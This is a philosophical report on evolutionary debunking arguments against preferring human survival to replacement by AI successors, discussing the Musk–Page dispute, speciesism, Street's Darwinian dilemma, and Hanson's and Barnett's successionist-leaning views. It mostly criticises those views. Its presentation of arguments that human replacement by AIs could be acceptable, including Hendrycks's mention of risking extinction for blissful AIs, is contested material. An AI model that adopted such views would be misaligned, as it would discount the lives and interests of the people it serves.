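# Evolutionary debunking arguments against valuing human survival

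## What it means to value human survival

An evolutionary debunking argument is meant to discredit a belief by showing that people hold it because of how their ancestors evolved, not because it is true. Some philosophers direct such arguments at morality as a whole, others at single moral convictions. This report concerns the conviction that humanity should survive. In its simplest form, the argument is that people want humanity to survive, rather than give way to artificial minds, only because evolution made them favour their own group, and that a preference with that origin lacks justification. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett have argued along these lines.

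In this debate, valuing human survival means preferring, other things equal, a future that contains human beings to one that contains only AI successors. AI successors are artificial minds that would carry on civilisation after humans had died out or lost their place in it. Someone who prefers a human future to a dead planet does not necessarily value human survival in this sense, because they could still be indifferent between humans and AI successors. Successionism is the view that replacing humanity with AI successors would be acceptable or even good.

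### The quarrel between Musk and Page

The dispute became widely known through a falling-out between Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes them arguing at a party in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds go free instead of stopping or enslaving them. He thought life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating certain life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

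Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a similar scene at a birthday party in 2013. Fox Business's *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* retells it. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, and Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. Musk responded to the insult by saying that yes, he was pro-human. The dates conflict, but the two men may have had the argument more than once. In Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist*, Musk recalls long talks about AI safety at Page's house in Palo Alto.

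Musk accepted the label "speciesist" in a television interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023. "Yes, I'm a specist, okay. You got me," he said, in Fox Business's transcription. When Carlson asked why anyone would not be one, Musk replied that some people in Silicon Valley think all consciousness deserves equal treatment, whether digital or biological, and that he disagreed. The columnist Brendan O'Neill, who reports the exchange in *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it*, also accepts the label.

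Three years later Musk told the story in court, where he was suing OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded, for betraying its non-profit mission. On 28 April 2026 he told a jury in Oakland that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. In *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, The Indian Express quotes his testimony about a harsher exchange, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. OpenAI's lead lawyer told the jurors that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes". The jury rejected the suit in May, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict did not establish what Page believed.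 The bleakest account of Page's view comes from Musk, an opponent of that view who was testifying in his own lawsuit more than a decade after the event. Tegmark, a bystander who published his account within about two years, describes Page as predicting a good outcome, not as indifferent to humans being killed.

### Four attitudes

Musk's side of the quarrel shifts from telling to telling. When he asks about AI wiping everyone out, he is worried about killing. When he says he likes humanity, he is expressing attachment to a species, and when he asks whether digital life would destroy everything people care about, the worry is about values. On television he went further and denied that digital and biological consciousness deserve equal treatment. These are four attitudes, and a person can hold any one of them without the others:

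(a) A human's interests count for more than the like interests of a non-human.

(b) The continued existence of humanity is good in itself.

(c) No one should kill or displace the people now alive.

(d) Beings with human values should shape the future, whether their bodies are flesh or silicon.

Attitude (a) is speciesism in the strict sense. Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, traces the word to Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist in Oxford, who coined it in 1970 as a parallel to racism and circulated it in a leaflet about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer defined it in *Animal Liberation* (1975) as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species, which makes speciesism a fault by definition. It is more useful to define it as giving the similar interests of two beings different weight because of their species, and to leave open whether that is wrong.

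Singer asks for equal consideration of like interests, not equal treatment. A dog cannot use a vote, so denying it one does not wrong it. He also allows that death can be a greater loss to a being that is aware of its own existence over time, so he can rank a person's death as worse than the death of many animals without appealing to species. This gives humans no advantage over AI successors with equally rich minds. Some self-declared speciesists may not be speciesists in this sense. O'Neill, for example, defends the special standing of humans on the ground that no machine will ever be conscious or feel joy and pain. If he is right, machines have no interests to weigh, and Singer could agree with him about machines. The disagreement over (a) starts only when AI successors have interests like those of humans.

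Partiality, the wider notion, means giving more weight to some beings because of their relation to oneself, as parents do with their children. Singer took his statement of the impartial view, which gives no such extra weight, from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that one individual's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. Speciesism is a form of partiality when it favours humans because they are one's own kind. It can also rest on the belief that humans have a higher rank, which any fair observer, human or not, ought to recognise. Attitude (b) has the same two versions. A person may treasure humanity because they belong to it, or because they think the universe contains something valuable as long as humans are in it, much as one might think of a great work of art.

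### A painless replacement

A single imaginary case separates the four attitudes. Over a few centuries, people gradually and freely stop having children because they would rather do other things. The last humans die in old age, without pain or regret, and AI successors who are conscious and live good lives carry on civilisation. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) tells a similar optimistic story, in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember their human forebears fondly, and leave humans to stay on Earth or die out. He can imagine regarding such an outcome as "basically fine".

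Someone who holds only (c) has no objection to the case, since nobody in it kills or displaces anybody. They would have one if a company had secretly sterilised the population, or if the last generations had longed in vain for descendants, because living people would then have suffered a wrong or a loss. Even some utilitarians could object to these versions. In *There are two moral worldviews*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter notes that a utilitarian who adds up or averages well-being may have to accept replacement by AIs that produce more of it, whereas one who counts the preferences of particular people need not. In the original case, though, the last humans do not wish for descendants.

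For the holder of (d), the answer depends on what the AI successors are like, and "flourishing" leaves much of that open. Alexander would want to know whether they are conscious, whether they are distinct individuals or something more like a hive mind, and whether they have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, and the holder of (d) objects to this as strongly as anyone. The AI successors in the painless case are conscious. If they are also kind, curious and fond of music, the holder of (d) can be content with them and may see them as heirs, but would object if they flourished in some way that no human would recognise or care about.

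Someone who holds (b) objects to AI successors replacing humans, whatever the successors are like. On this view, something good in itself has been lost, even if the happiness of other beings might make up for the loss.

Attitude (a) concerns how to weigh interests against each other, and in this case no living human's interests conflict with anyone else's. A speciesist who cares only about the interests of people who actually exist therefore has nothing to object to. The objection arises when the speciesist also counts the well-being of the people who would have lived had humanity continued. Let H be the total well-being in that human future and A the total well-being in the future of the AI successors. The speciesist multiplies human well-being by some weight w greater than 1 and regrets the replacement whenever wH is greater than A. Someone who holds (b), and is otherwise impartial, adds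 a value V for the existence of humanity and regrets the replacement whenever H + V is greater than A. An impartial person who only adds up well-being regrets it when H is greater than A. If H equals A, the speciesist and the believer in (b) both prefer the human future, while the person who only adds up well-being is indifferent. This is the preference for human survival, "other things equal". The preference need not be absolute. If w is 2, for example, a speciesist would welcome AI successors who had three times the well-being. Only someone who gives w or V no upper limit would reject the replacement however much well-being the successors had.

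The debunking argument therefore targets (a) and (b), the attitudes that can still support an objection when nobody suffers and the AI successors are as admirable as one likes. It does not challenge (c), which a wholly impartial person can hold, because an impartial person opposes killing anyone and would condemn humans just as firmly for exterminating a population of conscious machines. Alexander illustrates this with a fleet of aliens, more advanced than humans and presumably just as conscious, on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. He expects that even Page would side with the humans, and he doubts that this would be speciesist, any more than it was racist for a Native American not to want English colonists to wipe out his people. The aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property. Similarly, Musk did not have to be speciesist to be appalled by the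 answer he attributes to Page, because he had asked about AI wiping out all humans, which (c) is enough to condemn.

Attitude (d) is a borderline target for debunking arguments. Someone may want kindness and curiosity to last because they think these are good in any creature, which is an impartial reason. But if someone wants human values to prevail because they are human, a critic could ask the same questions about where that wish came from.

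### The argument in steps

Some people who hold the preference agree with its critics about where it came from. The opponent of successionism whose post set off the discussion in *There are two moral worldviews* writes that she has a preference for her own kind, "hardwired in me from biology", and compares it to preferring her family to strangers with similar traits. A commenter answers that he too has a hardwired preference, for hurting people who oppose him vigorously, and works hard to keep it in check. Having a drive, he adds, is not the same as endorsing it. The debunking argument turns that kind of doubt into a series of steps:

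1. People prefer human survival because evolution disposed them to favour their own group. (The causal premise.)

2. Evolution would have given them this disposition whether or not human survival was really better than replacement by AI successors, so the disposition is not a reliable guide to which is better. (The epistemic premise.)

3. People have no other good reason to think human survival better. (No independent support.)

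4. So the belief that human survival is better, other things equal, is unjustified. (The conclusion about justification.)

5. So people should accept AI successors, or even prefer them. (The further conclusion about AI successors.)

Any debunking argument needs a causal premise and an epistemic premise. The causal premise is a question for psychology and biology, and it is not obviously true, since no early human met an artificial mind or had to choose between one and the whole of humanity. A preference for one's own band or tribe would have to broaden a great deal to become a wish for the species to continue.

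Premise 2 raises a philosophical difficulty, because calling a disposition an unreliable guide assumes that there is something for it to be right or wrong about. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, accept that assumption. The forum writer grants that a moral realist would find it hard to justify valuing her particular likeness, but says she is describing what she wants. She compares this to preferring her own family, which she does not expect other people to prefer to theirs. If her preference is just a desire, it is unclear how step 4 would undermine it, because that step concerns a belief and she may not have one.

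The argument fails without premise 3, which is easy to overlook. A person may fear snakes because evolution made primates fear them, and may also have read that some snakes are venomous. The evolutionary explanation doesn't undermine this second reason to fear them.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4. If someone learns that a biased judge awarded first prize to one of two paintings, they lose a reason to think that painting is better, but this doesn't give them a reason to prefer the other. To get from step 4 to a preference for AI successors, a successionist needs a further premise about what makes a future good, for example that only total well-being matters and that AI successors would have more of it. A debunking argument could also question the origins of people's belief in that premise.

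## How a debunking argument works

Philosophers use debunking arguments well outside ethics. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds them in disputes about colour, consciousness, mathematics, religion and time, among other topics. All of them move from a claim about what explains, or fails to explain, why people think something to a poor verdict on their grounds for thinking it. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, states the pattern as two premises and a conclusion:

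1. Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes that p.

2. Epistemic premise: X is an "off-track" process.

3. Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

A process is off track if the beliefs it produces do not depend on what is true. One of Kahane's examples is flipping a coin to decide what to believe. An off-track process need not be random, though. Kahane's other example is a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so even if he did the opposite.

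In the evolutionary version, p is a claim about what is good or right. Evolution leads people to believe p by giving them an intuition that p, meaning that p seems true to them without their inferring it from anything else.

François Jaquet illustrates the pattern in *Speciesism and Tribalism* with a woman called Pam, who comes home, sees a kangaroo at the kitchen table, and concludes that a marsupial has broken into her house. Then she remembers that she has eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms of a kind that makes people see marsupials. The mushrooms probably explain what she saw (the causal premise), and what people see under their influence is a poor guide to what is actually there (the epistemic premise). Pam's belief is therefore unjustified, though it may still be true.

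### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Pam's memory of the mushrooms is an undercutting defeater, because it takes away her reason to believe there is a kangaroo in the kitchen but gives her no reason to believe there isn't one. Jaquet then imagines that Pam has a perfectly reliable burglar alarm, which stayed silent all night. The silence is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that no animal broke in. It would outweigh what Pam saw even if she hadn't eaten the mushrooms.

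Without the alarm, Pam is in the same position as if she had never looked into the kitchen. She will probably still doubt that there is a kangaroo in it, but only because she already knew that kangaroos are rarely found in kitchens.

If evolution explains why people think human survival is better than replacement by AI successors, that explanation is like the mushrooms. It may discredit the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. An argument that human survival is not better, for example that equally good lives have equal worth whoever lives them, would be like the silent alarm. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" for this reason. Discrediting a belief at most makes its denial better supported relative to the belief than it was before, and the denial may have a debunking explanation of its own.

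### Two signs of an unreliable process

Philosophers disagree about what makes a way of forming beliefs defective. Jaquet leaves the question open because he thinks evidence of unreliability is evidence of a defect on any plausible view. He distinguishes two kinds of such evidence.

Some processes for forming beliefs have no connection with the truth. During the 2010 football World Cup, many people followed the predictions of Paul, an octopus in an aquarium. Anyone who believed the predictions ended up with true beliefs, but only by accident, because an octopus's choices have nothing to do with who will win a football match. Other processes, such as wishful thinking, horoscopes and hallucinations, have a record of false results. A person can know that horoscopes are often wrong without a theory of why.

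A critic who appeals to evolution's bad record has to name false beliefs that it has produced, and the other side has to agree that they are false. Arguing that evolution has no connection with moral truth doesn't require such examples. Jaquet makes both arguments against favouritism towards one's own group, citing racist beliefs as the bad record.

A belief can be justified even if the person would have held it had it been false, so the charge of having no connection with the truth can't be reduced to that test. Rach Cosker-Rowland (2019) explains why in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. Suppose a jury has eyewitnesses, fingerprints and DNA evidence against a defendant. If the defendant were innocent and the victim of a vast conspiracy, the jurors would have seen the same evidence and reached the same verdict. Their belief in the defendant's guilt is still justified, since they have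 no reason to suspect a conspiracy.

Cosker-Rowland's replacement principle has two conditions. There must be good reason to think that a particular process made p seem true, and people should believe that this process would have made p seem true even if p were false. Someone who has taken a pill that makes red things look blue meets both conditions when they see something that looks blue. The jurors do not meet the first. On this principle, a critic who wants to discredit the preference for human survival needs good reason to think that evolution produced it, and showing that evolution might have done so is not enough.

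### When origins matter

A debunking argument can look like the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Some have suggested that the disease was the source of his views on alienation. Even if it was, treating the diagnosis as an objection to those views would be absurd, because Marx gave reasons for them and a critic has to find fault with those reasons.

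The full causal history of any belief includes causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane suggests that if Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. This does not count against the theory, because Einstein formed his beliefs by a method that responds to evidence. A cause unrelated to a belief's truth undermines the belief only if it explains the belief so completely that it leaves no role for any process that tracks the truth.

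A belief's origin also matters less if the person later finds good reasons for it and keeps believing it for those reasons. Marx's illness may have drawn his attention to alienation and driven him to look for arguments, which may then have sustained his belief. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the off-track influence also shapes the person's later reasons. Even a rationalisation can happen to be a good argument. The belief could then be justified, but the person does not yet hold it for a reason that justifies it.

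According to Kahane, the origin of a moral belief matters most when no further argument supports it. People support some moral beliefs with others, but eventually they reach one that simply seems right to them, and it then becomes important to know why it seems right. In an exchange with Peter Singer that Jaquet quotes, the American judge Richard Posner defended the higher standing of humans over animals by calling it an intuition "deeper than any reason that could be given for it". Someone who rests a belief on intuition alone has no other support for it if a critic shows that the intuition would have occurred whether or not it was true.

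The debunking argument is strongest against someone who says only that a world without people would be worse. If they also give reasons for wanting humanity to survive, for instance that nobody can tell whether machines are conscious, an opponent has to answer those reasons. Kahane adds that someone who accepts that an intuition carries no weight has usually lost the motive to look for another justification, because people look for further support for a view when they already have some reason to think it true.

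### The difference in numbers

Probabilities make it easier to see how far an undercutting defeater can lower someone's confidence. Let T be the claim that human continuation has special worth, over and above the well-being it would contain. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in T, which means that they think it exactly as likely to be true as false. They then notice that they have a strong intuition, I, in favour of T. Suppose that people would have this intuition with probability 0.9 if T were true and with probability 0.3 if T were false. Bayes' theorem gives their new credence:

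P(T given I) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

The intuition counts as evidence because it is three times as likely to occur if T is true as it is if T is false. Now the person learns that evolution would have produced the intuition with probability 0.9 either way. The calculation becomes:

P(T given I) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5.

Their credence is back at 0.5, where it started, and the evolutionary explanation cannot lower it further. That would take evidence that is more likely if T is false than if T is true. Evidence three times as likely if T is false, for example, would lower their credence to 0.25. Such evidence would be a rebutting defeater, like Pam's alarm.

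The starting point of 0.5 is only an assumption. Someone who has other grounds for T might start at 0.8, rise to about 0.92 because of the intuition, and fall back to 0.8 when they learn of the evolutionary explanation, so they can still believe T. Someone who started at 0.2 would fall back to 0.2, but they already doubted T before they heard the evolutionary explanation.

A person may also be unsure whether the evolutionary explanation is correct. Suppose they give it a 50% chance of being correct, whether or not T is true. The probability of the intuition if T is false is then halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.6, and their credence in T is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. An evolutionary explanation that may be wrong still weakens the intuition as evidence for T, but does not make it worthless.

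Undercutting an intuition can leave someone's credence in T below its starting point in one case, when they also have an opposing intuition. Suppose they have the intuition that mere biology cannot affect how much a being matters, and that this intuition is three times as likely to occur if T is false as if it is true. If the two intuitions are independent, they cancel out and leave the person at 0.5. Take away the evidence for T and their credence falls to 0.25. Jaquet relies on a similar shift in the case of animals, arguing that once people discount the intuition that humans matter more, their intuitions against speciesism tip the balance. But in such cases the credence falls because of the opposing intuition, which can have this effect only if it does not have an equally damaging explanation.

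### Local and global debunking

A local debunking argument challenges some moral beliefs but not others. One of Kahane's examples is how people feel about pain at different times. Most people would rather have had a great deal of pain yesterday than have a little tomorrow. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this attitude irrational and pointed out that it has an obvious evolutionary explanation. He thought the explanation shows only that nobody can defend the attitude by pointing out that everyone shares it, since everyone would share it even if it were unjustified. Kahane replies that if only intuition supports people's belief that the attitude is justified, and evolution explains that intuition, they are not justified in that belief.

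The argument against valuing human survival is local in the same way. Its advocates want to discredit that one preference and keep other values, such as well-being, for judging a future run by AI successors.

Global debunking arguments target all moral beliefs. The philosopher Richard Joyce starts from the claim that natural selection gave humans a moral sense because it helped them cooperate. People who feel that they must keep a bargain are less likely to break it for a quick gain. Joyce observes that this history doesn't presuppose that any act in the ancestral environment really was right or wrong. He concludes that people have no grounds for their moral beliefs, though he thinks they may have practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction.

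A conclusion as sweeping as Joyce's requires an equally sweeping causal premise. Kahane thinks it is enough that some evolutionary story is likely to be true, whichever one it is. He even says that a moral disposition that spread through chance changes in gene frequencies, without bringing any advantage, would be in a worse position, because its origin would be closer to a coin flip. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether any suitable story is available. Joyce had cited experiments in which American children of about three already distinguished moral rules from conventions, which suggested an inborn moral sense. Later studies found that the distinction can appear at other ages, sometimes as late as the late teens, and that different cultures draw it differently. In one study, Brazilians judged some odd sexual acts immoral, while Americans found them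 distasteful but merely unconventional. Such variation is what one would expect if children learn the distinction from those around them.

A gap in the global argument could help someone who wants to debunk only one belief. If evolution shaped some moral beliefs much more than others, people should lower their confidence in each belief according to how much evolution shaped it. Kahane accepts that this is possible in principle, but expects the affected beliefs to include many that debunkers want to keep.

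### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses a global argument for a different purpose. She argues against realism about all reasons and values, not just moral ones. A realist holds that Hitler was morally depraved regardless of what anyone thinks of him now or would think after any amount of reflection.

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. A creature that took danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would run off cliffs, and one that took kinship as a reason to do harm would attack its own young. Neither would leave many descendants. Across cultures, people tend to judge that their survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. These are the sort of judgements we would expect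 selection to favour. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help their offspring and those who have groomed them.

In her account, selection acted on simple tendencies to feel that something calls for a certain response, rather than on finished moral opinions. Those tendencies then influenced the judgements that people make in words. Culture and reflection have changed those judgements a great deal. But if humans had evolved to be more like lions, among which males often kill cubs that are not their own, human moral opinions would probably look very different.

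Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in, and Street argues that they have no acceptable explanation.

If they say there is no relation, then letting evolution shape one's values is like setting out for Bermuda and leaving the course to the wind and tides. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Likewise, it would be a coincidence if humans had come to value the right things out of everything that creatures could value. Without that coincidence, most human value judgements are probably mistaken.

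A realist may object that people have reflected on their values over thousands of years and corrected many of them. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but she denies that this answers the debunking argument. People can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, together with the non-moral facts. If evolution has contaminated all of their value judgements, then they are using contaminated judgements to correct other contaminated ones.

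If realists say instead that there is a relation, Street thinks they have to claim that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. She calls this the tracking account. It is a scientific hypothesis, so it has to compete with other hypotheses about why people value what they do. Street's alternative, the adaptive link account, is that certain attitudes spread because they led people to act in ways that helped them survive and reproduce. A reflex that pulls the hand away from a hot surface links a situation to a useful response. A feeling that we ought to help people who have helped us does the same, and it would have been just as useful if there were no moral truths.

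Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler, as it needs no independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because anyone can see why it helps an animal to notice a fire or a predator, while it is obscure how noticing an independent truth about value would have helped anybody have more children. It also explains more, including people's deep tendency to think that they may treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. On this account, the tendency evolved because those who had it directed their help towards relatives or people likely to return it. The tracking account would have to say that it evolved because outsiders really do deserve worse treatment, which many people no longer believe.

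Realists might also suggest that the ability to grasp moral truths is a by-product of some other ability, as the ability to do astrophysics presumably is, and that our ancestors never needed it. Street replies that such a specialised ability, like the human eye, is unlikely to have arisen by pure accident. If it grew out of a simpler ability to grasp truths about value, the realist has to explain where that simpler ability came from, and faces the same dilemma. Other realists deny that tracking is the only possible relation between evolved moral beliefs and moral truths. They appeal to some further fact, such as the goodness of survival, to explain why those beliefs tend to be true.

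Street concludes that realism is mistaken and that truths about value depend on the attitudes of creatures who value things. She finds it far-fetched that nothing is valuable or that most value judgements are false, and she blames realism for that result. On one version of this view, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after making all their value judgements fit together. Breaking one's bones is bad, on this view, because evolution led people to regard it as bad and they would still do so after examining that judgement in light of their other values. People can still be wrong, so someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if the rest of their values would lead them, on reflection, to give that opinion up.

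Koon (2021), in *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*, notes that the principles about justification that Street and Joyce relied on have met with serious objections, and tries to rebuild the debunking argument on a different principle. But if Street is right, an evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit the preference for human survival. One would have to ask whether the preference fits with a person's other values, many of which evolution also shaped. The epistemic premise seems to presuppose realism, as Kahane also points out, so a critic who uses it against valuing human survival has to explain how their own values escape Street's dilemma.

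## The claim that fear of AI successors is an evolved reaction

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, thinks that people who dread AI successors are reacting on instinct. His best-known statement of the argument is his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He writes that recent advances made human-level AI seem much more real, which set off "primal instinctive fears of the 'other'". In his view, genetic and cultural evolution gave people a deep fear of strange and powerful beings who live alongside them and might compete with them, and the stranger and more powerful the beings, the greater the fear. Hanson thinks this is why many people now compare future AIs to an invasion by hostile aliens.

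He objects to the comparison mainly because invading aliens would be rivals who already exist, whereas people alive today will make the AIs of the future. He therefore counts these AIs as descendants. Evolved creatures tend to favour their descendants, even very different ones, so a person who instinctively wants to fight their descendants for being strange is making a "huge evolutionary mistake".

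Hanson means "descendants" literally. He uses "genes" for whatever parts of a person code for behaviour, and he thinks that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value laughter, love, friendship, art, law and liberty. When AIs help build better AIs, they will tend to pass these on. He compares a person who opposes AI successors to someone who wants to ban space travel because people living in space might one day outnumber those on Earth. Nobody lives in space yet, and those who go will be descendants of people on Earth.

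### How the instinct might misfire

If natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, a human instinct to fight those descendants is puzzling. Hanson had offered an explanation a few months earlier in a blog post, *Fertile Factions* (2023). He calls a group a faction if people favour it more than self-interest would justify. A faction is fertile if its members share more of a person's genes or memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another) than the rest of the population does. Nations, religions, professions and fandoms can all be fertile factions, and selection can directly favour a habit of supporting them.

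A generation is an infertile faction, meaning that someone who promotes their own generation at the expense of later ones does not usually spread their genes or memes, because later generations should carry them too. Selection is therefore unlikely to have produced this habit directly. Hanson suggests that selection instead produced many loyalties to particular fertile factions, and that people generalised these into a simpler habit of supporting whoever resembles them. He compares this to sexual desire, which evolved because of fertile sex but extends to many infertile kinds.

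Hanson thinks that a faction opposed to expansion into new territory is usually infertile. One of his examples is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Some parents might want mirror children, who would be immune to ordinary diseases. Trying to stop these parents would protect people's own share of the gene pool only if they expected to be worse than average at having mirror children. Likewise, he argues, opposing AI successors makes evolutionary sense only for people who expect to pass on less of themselves to artificial minds than others will. AI successors could hold human memes and join human religions, nations and hobbies.

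Hanson presents this claim as a plausible conjecture about psychology. It also depends on what AIs will inherit from humans. One commenter on the post objects that artificial minds might have completely alien memes and mental features, in which case supporting them would end ours.

Hanson offers some evidence that partiality to humans drives opinion about AI. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), written after he had discussed AI risk with more than a dozen people, he reports that people who feel more partial to humans tend to expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at organising a revolt. They also tend to give AI experiences less moral value and to expect human values to change more slowly. Hanson says these correlations would be puzzling if partiality were not an important influence on opinion.

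But someone who concludes on other grounds that AIs will be dangerous has a reason to side with humans, and Hanson grants that causation can run in both directions. A commenter suggests a different common cause for people's pessimism about AIs and their attachment to humans. Many of the people Hanson talked to may believe that AIs will have no values, only a thoughtless drive to optimise something.

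### Distrusting instincts and deferring to selection

Hanson's case combines two arguments. One is a debunking argument:

1. People fear AI successors because they have over-generalised an instinct that evolved for dealing with rival groups.

2. AI successors are descendants, not a rival group, so the instinct misfires.

3. People should therefore not trust the fear.

The other is an argument from descent:

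1. Natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones.

2. AI successors would be our descendants.

3. People should therefore support AI successors instead of fighting them.

The argument from descent needs a further premise, that people should do what natural selection favours. Selection can favour a man who fathers dozens of children and abandons them, if enough of them survive, but few people would take this as a reason to do the same.

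The two arguments seem to conflict, since one discounts an attitude because it evolved and the other uses evolution as a guide to what is good. They do conflict if the debunking argument rests on the usual epistemic premise, that evolution would have produced an attitude whether or not it was correct. On that premise, the claim that evolution favors AI successors is no better a reason to welcome them than the fear is to oppose them.

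Hanson can avoid the conflict by distinguishing between an instinct and the result for which selection favoured it. He wrote in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that evolved brains behave roughly as if they valued having many descendants, at least in the environments where they evolved. The ancestral environment contained no artificial minds, so an instinct that once helped people to leave descendants might now hinder them. This reading makes the two arguments consistent, but "mistake" then means only that the fear fails to spread a person's genes and memes, and a person who does not care about spreading them has no reason to correct it. Hanson's comparison with sex works against him here, because hardly anyone thinks that a couple who use contraception are making a mistake just because selection favoured sexual desire for the offspring it produced.

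On a more modest reading, Hanson is only answering people who defend their fear by calling it natural. Without treating biology as an authority himself, he can reply that it does not support them. This would remove one defence of the fear, but it would not give anyone a reason to welcome AI successors.

Hanson goes further in *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality* (2026), where he compares the ordinary belief in stable, universal moral rules to astrology and claims that "The universe only speaks on morals via evolution". A commenter replies that it then matters whether moral realism is true. If it is true, Hanson needs a reason to think that evolution is a guide to the moral facts, which the usual epistemic premise of debunking arguments denies. If it is false, there may be no moral facts for evolution to reveal, and saying that evolution favours a habit means only that the habit spreads.

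Hanson gives a more practical reason to respect selection in *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias* (2026). He says that adaptation need not be anyone's only value, but that no value lasts long unless it belongs to a fairly adaptive package. It is like having an hour to pack one suitcase before an invading army arrives. The contents matter, but packing and leaving in time matters more. People with almost any values could accept this advice. But it gives someone who wants human beings to exist no reason to favour AI successors over humans, since a future without humans would lack what they wanted to preserve. Such a person should conclude that humans need to become more adaptive.

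Some of Hanson's critics say that AIs are descendants only metaphorically. Hanson replies in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026) that, in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier thing and has a similar tendency because the earlier thing caused it to. By this definition, a novel is a descendant of its author, and a pebble that rolls because another pebble hit it is technically a descendant of that other pebble. The definition easily covers AIs, but it is so broad that being a descendant becomes a poor reason for sacrifice, since nobody owes anything to a pebble. One commenter argues that biology and tradition have taught people to care about their biological children, and that calling AIs descendants does not extend that care to them.

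Hanson accepts that some descendants deserve more support than others, namely those that inherit more of our features, need our help most, do the least harm to other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. AIs that killed everyone's children would rank low by these criteria. So by his own standard, whether to support AI successors depends partly on how dangerous they are.

### Barnett's charge of bias

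Matthew Barnett also thinks that many people prioritise the human species because of bias, but for different reasons. He is criticising longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Many of them want to delay advanced AI, arguing that a catastrophe that destroyed the whole future would lose so much value that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a long delay.

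Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would leave no civilisation behind. But if AIs replaced humans, civilisation would continue and might contain as much well-being as a human one. To treat the two catastrophes alike, longtermists have to assume that an AI civilisation would be worth far less than a human one, and Barnett finds little in their writings to support this. He suspects a bias that automatically favours humans over artificial minds. As a test, he suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the standard arguments and seeing whether they still sound impartial.

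He doesn't think human extinction would be acceptable. He calls the death of everyone alive a devastating tragedy, and he objects to delay partly because it would hold back medical advances that could save living people. His stated position is therefore milder than the one that Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, attributes to utilitarians at AI companies. Hendrycks says they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

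Barnett offers no evolutionary explanation of the bias. He mentions past mass extinctions and the way each human generation replaces the last as precedents for one form of life giving way to another, not to explain why people prefer humans. His charge is therefore not a debunking argument, because it lacks a causal premise.

The charge may still succeed as an accusation of inconsistency. Someone who claims to count all well-being equally cannot give humans extra weight without a reason, wherever the wish to do so comes from. The charge has less force against someone who openly says that the existence of humanity is good in itself. When readers told Barnett that they valued human civilisation for its own sake, he answered that they were entitled to, but that this was an extra commitment that did not follow from impartial utilitarianism.

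Hanson's account may not supply the missing premise, because it fits badly with Barnett's view of ordinary people. He thinks most of them care about themselves and their families and give little thought to the survival of the species, and that the people around him are unusual in caring so much. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years, dies in pain, and is replaced by a new set of humans. Barnett expects most people to choose the utopia, though he cites no survey.

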